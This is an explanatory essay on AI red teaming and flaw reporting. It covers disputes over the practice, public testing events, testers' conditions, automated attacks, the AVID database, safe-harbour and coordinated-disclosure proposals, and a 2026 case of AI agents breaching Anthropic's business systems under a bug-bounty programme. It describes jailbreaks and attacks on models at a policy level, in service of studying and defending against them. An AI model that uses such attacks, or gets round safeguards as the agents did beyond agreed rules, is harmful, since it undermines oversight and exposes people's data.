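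People with a background in security often object to calling this work red teaming. Pearce said that much of it is ordinary checking that companies should have finished before release, whereas a red team is for "the stuff you haven't considered". Gavin, who also works in cybersecurity, described colleagues who deny that testing for fairness or transparency counts as red teaming. Other practitioners think the term's meaning is still open and would rather experiment than enforce a definition. Singh and colleagues lean towards this second view, but they also want AI testers to regain the broader curiosity of older red teaming by asking who built a model, what it will connect to and what safeguards surround it.

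This dispute is partly about the term "red teaming", which matters because it reassures people. When a company announces that it has red-teamed a product, a customer can't tell whether specialists examined the whole organisation or a few contractors spent an afternoon typing rude prompts. An appendix to the 2025 report lists twelve design choices, including who leads the exercise, how much access the testers get, how they are paid and whether anyone publishes the results. Disclosing those choices would help more than defining the term, because customers would know what the exercise involved whatever the company called it.

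Practitioners also disagree about who is qualified to red team. Zhì, an expert on AI governance, complained that vendors recruit testers with no relevant training and that nobody asks why their results should be valid. Grace, who audits algorithms, felt that experts like her don't represent the people who will use these tools. Both can be right, since finding a subtle security hole takes different knowledge from noticing an insult. Roxana Daneshjou, a doctor who also works on machine learning, pointed out that questions from the US medical licensing exam don't reflect the practice of medicine, and that a practising physician knows where a model is likely to go wrong. A community college student at DEF CON needed no technical knowledge to find a gap. She asked a model about her small home town in India and got a generic answer.

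A harder problem is that testers who try to make a model misbehave don't use it as most people do, so their results may not show how often it breaks its rules in everyday use. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," Paras said. David, another algorithm auditor, gave the example of an image generator that draws every nurse as a white woman, a bias that does little damage if nobody uses it to draw nurses. He wanted two stages of evaluation. Before release, people would imagine what could go wrong, and afterwards researchers would study what users actually do and what happens to them.

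### What happens to the findings

Paras compared red teaming to a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. A positive result probably means there is a problem, but a negative one is only weak evidence that there isn't. He added that nobody uses a red team to prove a system safe. That takes a separate phase of measurement, in which a company collects more examples, looks for patterns and decides whether it is dealing with a known harm or a new one. Companies can't measure everything at once, so they start with the harms they consider priorities.

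Fixing a problem can also be difficult. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Observers generally attributed this to an earlier fix that added diversity terms to users' requests so that, for instance, pictures of chief executives would not all show white men. The fix addressed a real bias but led to inaccurate pictures of historical groups that were not diverse. Jasmine said that the people who train a model know how to change it but can't see how customers will adapt and use it, while those closer to the customers have more power to prevent harm but know less about how to change the model.

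Contracted testers rarely learned what came of their work. David took part in one exercise and could not tell whether the developer had changed its filters or its content policy as a result. Some contractors avoided raising a safety issue with the company that hired them because they feared their confidentiality agreement would then stop them from writing about it. One such case shows that the process can break down, but 26 interviews can't show how often it does. Publishing every result might not solve this. Singh and colleagues note that firms that expect embarrassment may order easier or fewer tests.

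### What the public is there for

All three public events gave people models that companies had already built. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of unequal power, because the public can report a system's faults but has no say in its development. They compare the prompts and labels that participants produce to the "report" button on social media, which limits complaints to a few categories. Developers can rightly answer that no model is ever finished and that feedback helps train the next one, but this gives the public more influence over how a model behaves than over what it is for.

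Public feedback can be instrumental or deliberative. Instrumental feedback helps a developer improve a system, for example by supplying harmful outputs for training a filter. Deliberative feedback contributes to public debate about what a technology is for, who benefits from it and who is responsible for the harm it causes. An event can do well at one and badly at the other. Adversarial Nibbler, a 2023 challenge to find innocent-looking requests that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures, was mainly instrumental. The Greenwood event was mainly deliberative, and DEF CON had some of both.

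The figures from DEF CON concern only the instrumental side. The evidence on the deliberative side comes from interviews, in which participants were divided. Amari, a student at DEF CON, valued the chance to learn and wanted more people from the Black community to hear about such events. Another student, Zuri, liked the idea of shifting power but worried that companies were improving their image while "harvesting data". A participant in Greenwood thought most people in the room were beginners and that the organisers had given them too much at once, like feeding "caviar to a baby". Singh and colleagues did not test what anyone had learned, so their claim that these events educate the public rests on participants' accounts.

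Not everyone thinks the public should be more involved. Samantha, a specialist in AI risk who helped organise a public event, said that people don't care about design details and "just want to be protected". This is a fair objection to public participation, since most people are happy to leave the testing of lifts and medicines to inspectors. The analogy is weaker for offensive or demeaning output, because the people insulted know things about it that an inspector may not.

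### The testers' working conditions

Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, ask who does the testing and on what terms. They argue from earlier research on related kinds of work, especially content moderation, and say their essay does not rest on a particular study of red teamers or on internal information from Microsoft.

Gillespie and colleagues see a pattern from social media repeating in red teaming. Social media companies first let their own engineers decide what was harmful, often by gut feeling, and those engineers underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. The companies then passed much of the work to contractors. Salaried red teamers have job security but may be unable to refuse a task or speak about it in public. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, mostly from cybersecurity and from the teams that police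 online platforms. Companies may compensate such experts with prestige or free use of a model instead of money. Crowdworkers and overseas vendors rank lower, and their conditions are harder to trace. Gillespie and colleagues also warn of the psychological harm of provoking vile material for a living.

The interviews by Singh and colleagues support part of this. Emma, an academic whom several companies had hired as a tester, found the work rewarding and said she learned from every model, but noted that she did not depend on it for her income. Pay also affects the quality of the results. Anthropic's researchers found that some crowdworkers wrote one template and swapped words in it, which raised their earnings but added little to the data. The comparison with moderators gives good reason to worry about psychological harm to red teamers, but a survey of red teamers would be better evidence.

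### When there is a real adversary

Singh and colleagues end by questioning the picture of AI as an outside force from which society needs protection. In their view, AI and society shape each other, because people build AI out of human language and use it in workplaces and homes that already have inequalities. Many failures involve no attacker. In 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked an Air Canada chatbot a question and booked flights relying on its wrong answer that he could claim the bereavement fare afterwards. A Canadian tribunal found the airline liable in 2024.

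For everyday harms like this one, Singh and colleagues propose a "reasonable expectation of safety", adapted from the "reasonable expectation of privacy". They would ask whether a person used the system as its rules intended and whether the public would regard that person's expectation of safety as reasonable. These questions are good ones for a chatbot that misleads customers, but they help much less against someone who wants to make a weapon, because that person breaks the rules on purpose and the victims may never have used the system.

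There is a strong case for using small teams of experts to test for dangers of that kind. Hardly anyone disputes that helping to plan a biological attack counts as a failure, which meets the condition that Friedler and colleagues set for red teaming to work. Members of the public lack the knowledge to judge whether an answer would be dangerous, and publishing the successful attempts could do harm. Experts can also run a controlled comparison. In a 2023 exercise at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, teams played attackers and planned attacks, some with a language model and some without, so the researchers could see what the model added to information already on the internet. The crowd at DEF CON had no comparison group. Singh and colleagues themselves observe that people who test for deliberate attacks use the broader methods, such as simulations, more than people who study harm to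 ordinary users do.

Automated testing makes it possible to try many more prompts. In DeepMind's 2022 experiment, one language model wrote prompts, a second answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. This covered about ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's study with crowdworkers. The researchers also traced offensive replies to a joke that appeared hundreds of times in the training data, which they could recommend removing. But the classifier can be biased and flag harmless text that mentions, for example, Muslims. Sam, who works on responsible AI in industry, asked how anyone could trust a model used to attack other models, given that a person must still decide what to do about the results.

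Anthropic wrote in June 2024 that automated attacks might be less novel and creative than those people devise. That judgement is probably out of date, now that models solve open problems in mathematics. The review of expert and automated methods by Singh and colleagues stops in late 2024, so their preference for human testers needs checking against newer systems. Their point about values is less dated, because even if a model finds a million unusual replies, someone still has to decide which are harmful.

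None of these studies measures whether red teaming reduces harm. Researchers could answer part of that question with a design like RAND's. They would take two copies of a model, repair one using a red team's findings, and give both to new testers who don't know which is which. If the repaired copy failed less often, including on prompts the red team had not used, the exercise would have made the model harder to misuse. To find out whether people like Moffatt were better off, the researchers would need reports of what went wrong for users before and after the repair.

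## Reporting flaws found by outsiders

Red teams usually test an AI system at its developer's invitation, but other people also come across flaws. A flaw is a condition of the system that leads to undesirable behaviour, whether or not it is a security hole. Blili-Hamelin has worked on how to record these flaws and how to protect the people who report them.

### What AVID records

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is a public catalogue of the ways AI systems fail, similar to the lists that security specialists keep for ordinary software. According to AVID's *Database*, a "report" describes one occurrence with evidence, while a "vulnerability" describes a failure that recurs. There are four types of report. An "issue" is based on one or a few examples, an "advisory" on several incidents, and a "measurement" on data and a metric. If the measured result passes a threshold or a statistical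 test, the report is a "detection".

Blili-Hamelin led the taxonomy part of AVID, and the project's *Taxonomy Library* describes two ways of sorting flaws. Auditors can sort them by their effect on security, ethics or performance. A chatbot that reveals a stored card number would go under security, an image generator that draws every nurse as a white woman under ethics, and a chatbot that gets an airline's refund rules wrong under performance. Developers can instead sort flaws by the stage where they arise, with six stages from understanding the business problem to deployment. If the nurse pictures came from unbalanced training data, the developer would look at data preparation.

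In 2026, Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID* a rebuilt database with 277 new reports and plans for a release every week or two. AVID now covers only general-purpose AI, including the tools and agents that developers build around models, and keeps its older records as legacy entries. The team has stopped adding vulnerabilities until the field agrees on what an "AI vulnerability" is. Users can now choose among several taxonomies, including AVID's own, which suits a subject where people disagree about what counts as harm.

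The database is active, but many of the 277 reports are not discoveries by members of the public. The first 58 entries for 2026 are security advisories that had already appeared elsewhere. At least 50 more come from running one automated scanner, garak, on one model, Moonshot's Kimi K2. Majumdar's other sources are mainly jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and failures that technology companies reported. The ethics part of the taxonomy probably covers far fewer reports than the security part.

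### Safe harbour

In 2024 most AI companies' terms of service banned much of what testers do, including attempts to get round safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to exempt research done in good faith. Blili-Hamelin is one of the paper's 23 authors.

The authors knew of suspended accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, for instance, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". They withheld most other cases to protect the researchers involved. Their wider account of the obstacles comes from informal conversations with colleagues, which they admit leaves out anyone the rules had deterred from testing at all. This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how common they were.

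Longpre and colleagues propose two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company agrees not to sue testers who follow its published rules. Those rules would require testers to stay within the systems the company has opened to them, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential, usually for 90 days. They also propose that the company should not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. But no company can promise immunity from criminal law, and asking an image model for illegal pictures can be a crime whatever the motive.

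A company can suspend a researcher's account without suing, so the paper also proposes a technical safe harbour that would protect researchers from suspension. This is harder to arrange, because a researcher and an attacker may type the same prompts. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

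One worry is that attackers would exploit these promises. The authors reply that anyone who breaks the law or the rules loses the protection. That works well for lawsuits, because a court judges conduct after the fact, but less well for suspensions, which may be the only way to stop an attack in progress. Vetting looks safer than appeals for dangerous subjects, though it brings back some of the gatekeeping that the authors dislike.

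In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the authors still found its scope ambiguous.

### The 2025 proposals

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published at ICML in 2025, turns from protecting researchers to what should happen to their findings. Shayne Longpre of MIT led the work, and Blili-Hamelin is one of its 34 authors. In a talk of the same title, Longpre (2025) said that people who find a flaw usually tell nobody, email one company or post it on social media. People who find ordinary security holes, by contrast, have legal protection, platforms for reporting them and a chance of being paid. Google alone had paid them $12 million in the previous year.

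Longpre and Appel summarise the proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would get a checklist for responsible testing and a standard report form. They would use the form to record the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates, with tags to help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they should also report how often the bad output appears.

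Developers would offer a safe harbour and, instead of just an email address, a reporting channel where people can stay anonymous and follow the repair. They would also pay "flaw bounties", which extend the rewards companies pay for finding security holes (bug bounties) to problems of safety and trustworthiness.

Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who can help fix the flaw. This matters because many flaws are transferable, meaning a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. The center would also decide how long a sensitive flaw stays confidential.

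### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot in Swahili for a child's dose of a common painkiller and gets the adult dose. She asks 50 times in slightly different words, and the answer is wrong 12 times. Two other companies' chatbots make the same mistake, because all three were trained on the same badly translated leaflet.

Today she may not know whom to tell. The first company's bounty covers only security holes, and her repeated questions about overdoses might get her account suspended. She emails the company anyway. If someone there reads the message, they may add a filter for her exact wording. Nobody tells the other two companies or the publisher of the leaflet.

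Under the proposed arrangements, the pharmacist first checks that the rules allow her test and protect her account. She then files a report giving the model's version, her prompts and the failure rate of 24 per cent. The centre repeats the test, finds the same fault in the other two models, and alerts all three developers, the publisher and the maker of a health app that runs on one of the models. The developers correct the data or retrain their models, and she tests them again with new wording. After an agreed delay the centre publishes the case, and AVID can record it as a measurement.

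Even then, she could see no wrong answers in 50 new attempts while the flaw remained. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. That is too high for a child's medicine, so she or the developer would need many more attempts.

### Who accepts such reports now

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ways of reporting flaws in their paper on FLARE-AI, the reporting system that followed from this work. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's bug-bounty page to 53 at MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

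Of the three developers in the survey, OpenAI has the clearest route for reporting flaws that are not security holes. Its public form for content that breaks its policies is separate from its security bounty. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack. Its AI bounty covers three of them, and it sends complaints about content elsewhere. Anthropic's form was for security vulnerabilities, and its bounty for model safety was open only to invited researchers. Anthropic has since closed its separate disclosure programme and directs those reports to its bug bounty. Someone with the pharmacist's problem could report it fairly easily to OpenAI, but less easily to the other two.

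FLARE-AI is meant to remove that difficulty by accepting every kind of flaw and sending one report to many recipients. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled software vulnerabilities. Its staff will review reports and contact the affected developers where warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. An established body may thus take on much of the work that the 2025 paper proposed for a new centre.

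Legislators may adopt a narrower definition of what to report. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit without authorization. The wrong dose would not qualify, because it involved no attack.

### Objections

Easier reporting could overwhelm developers with weak reports. Longpre and colleagues propose to address this by collecting better information, such as steps to reproduce the flaw, failure rates and tags. But people are less likely to finish a long form, so FLARE-AI requires only six fields and makes the rest optional. A developer could still receive thousands of reports with little detail, and automatic forwarding would send each one to several companies. AI also makes reports easier to write. AVID now has a tool that turns a single web address into a report ready for submission. The objection stands for now, because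 Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI speeds up the sorting of reports.

Reports could also help attackers. The 2025 paper proposes delaying publication, and FLARE-AI does not keep reports on its own servers. Its designers concede that gathering information about unrepaired flaws creates a target. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Delaying publication helps less when anyone can download a model's weights, because the developer cannot repair copies that people already have.

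Secrecy has drawbacks too. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with its Mythos model. Anthropic at first limited what partners could share outside the group. After criticism, it let them tell other firms, government agencies, software maintainers and the public, as Computing reported in *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

The paper says less about reported flaws that nobody fixes. Research on conventional software has found that disclosure makes companies release fixes much faster, presumably because missing a deadline would embarrass them. But people mostly agree on what counts as a fix for conventional software, and they often don't when a model is biased or unreliable. A reporting system also needs money and staff set aside for fixes, as the 2023 policy brief recommended for red teaming.

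### Outside scrutiny in 2026

In October 2026 a dispute broke out over the rules for testers. The security startup Cathedral had run AI agents under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reports that the agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the *Washington Post*, adds that they reached salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations with its models, or the models' code or weights.

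Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Post*. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

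The repair went quickly. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It kept the supplier's software switched off until the supplier confirmed a fix.

The 2024 model rules would not have settled the dispute. They require a tester who comes across other people's data to stop, report it at once and delete all copies. Outsiders can't check what Cathedral's agents opened or when they stopped, so somebody independent would have to decide whether Cathedral complied. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial at DEF CON in 2024 in which an independent panel ruled on disputed flaw reports. A panel for real break-ins would need access to both sides' logs, and companies would have to agree in advance to accept its rulings.

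In June, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a case that shows what can happen when people disagree about how serious a flaw is. The decision reportedly followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and came amid concern about Chinese access to Mythos. Nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

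Anthropic believed that a jailbreak had prompted the restrictions. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, the company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. A standard report, with a neutral body repeating the test on several models, would have given officials better evidence than the word of two companies.

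People who only use a company's models can't easily see some problems, such as gaps in its internal monitoring. Internal teams have deeper access, and Longpre wants outside testing to add to the work of these teams and invited evaluators, not replace it. But Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 about conflicts of interest when companies choose their own evaluators. An independent evaluator with access to a company's records could check how many flaw reports the company receives, how many of the flaws it fixes and how long the fixes take.
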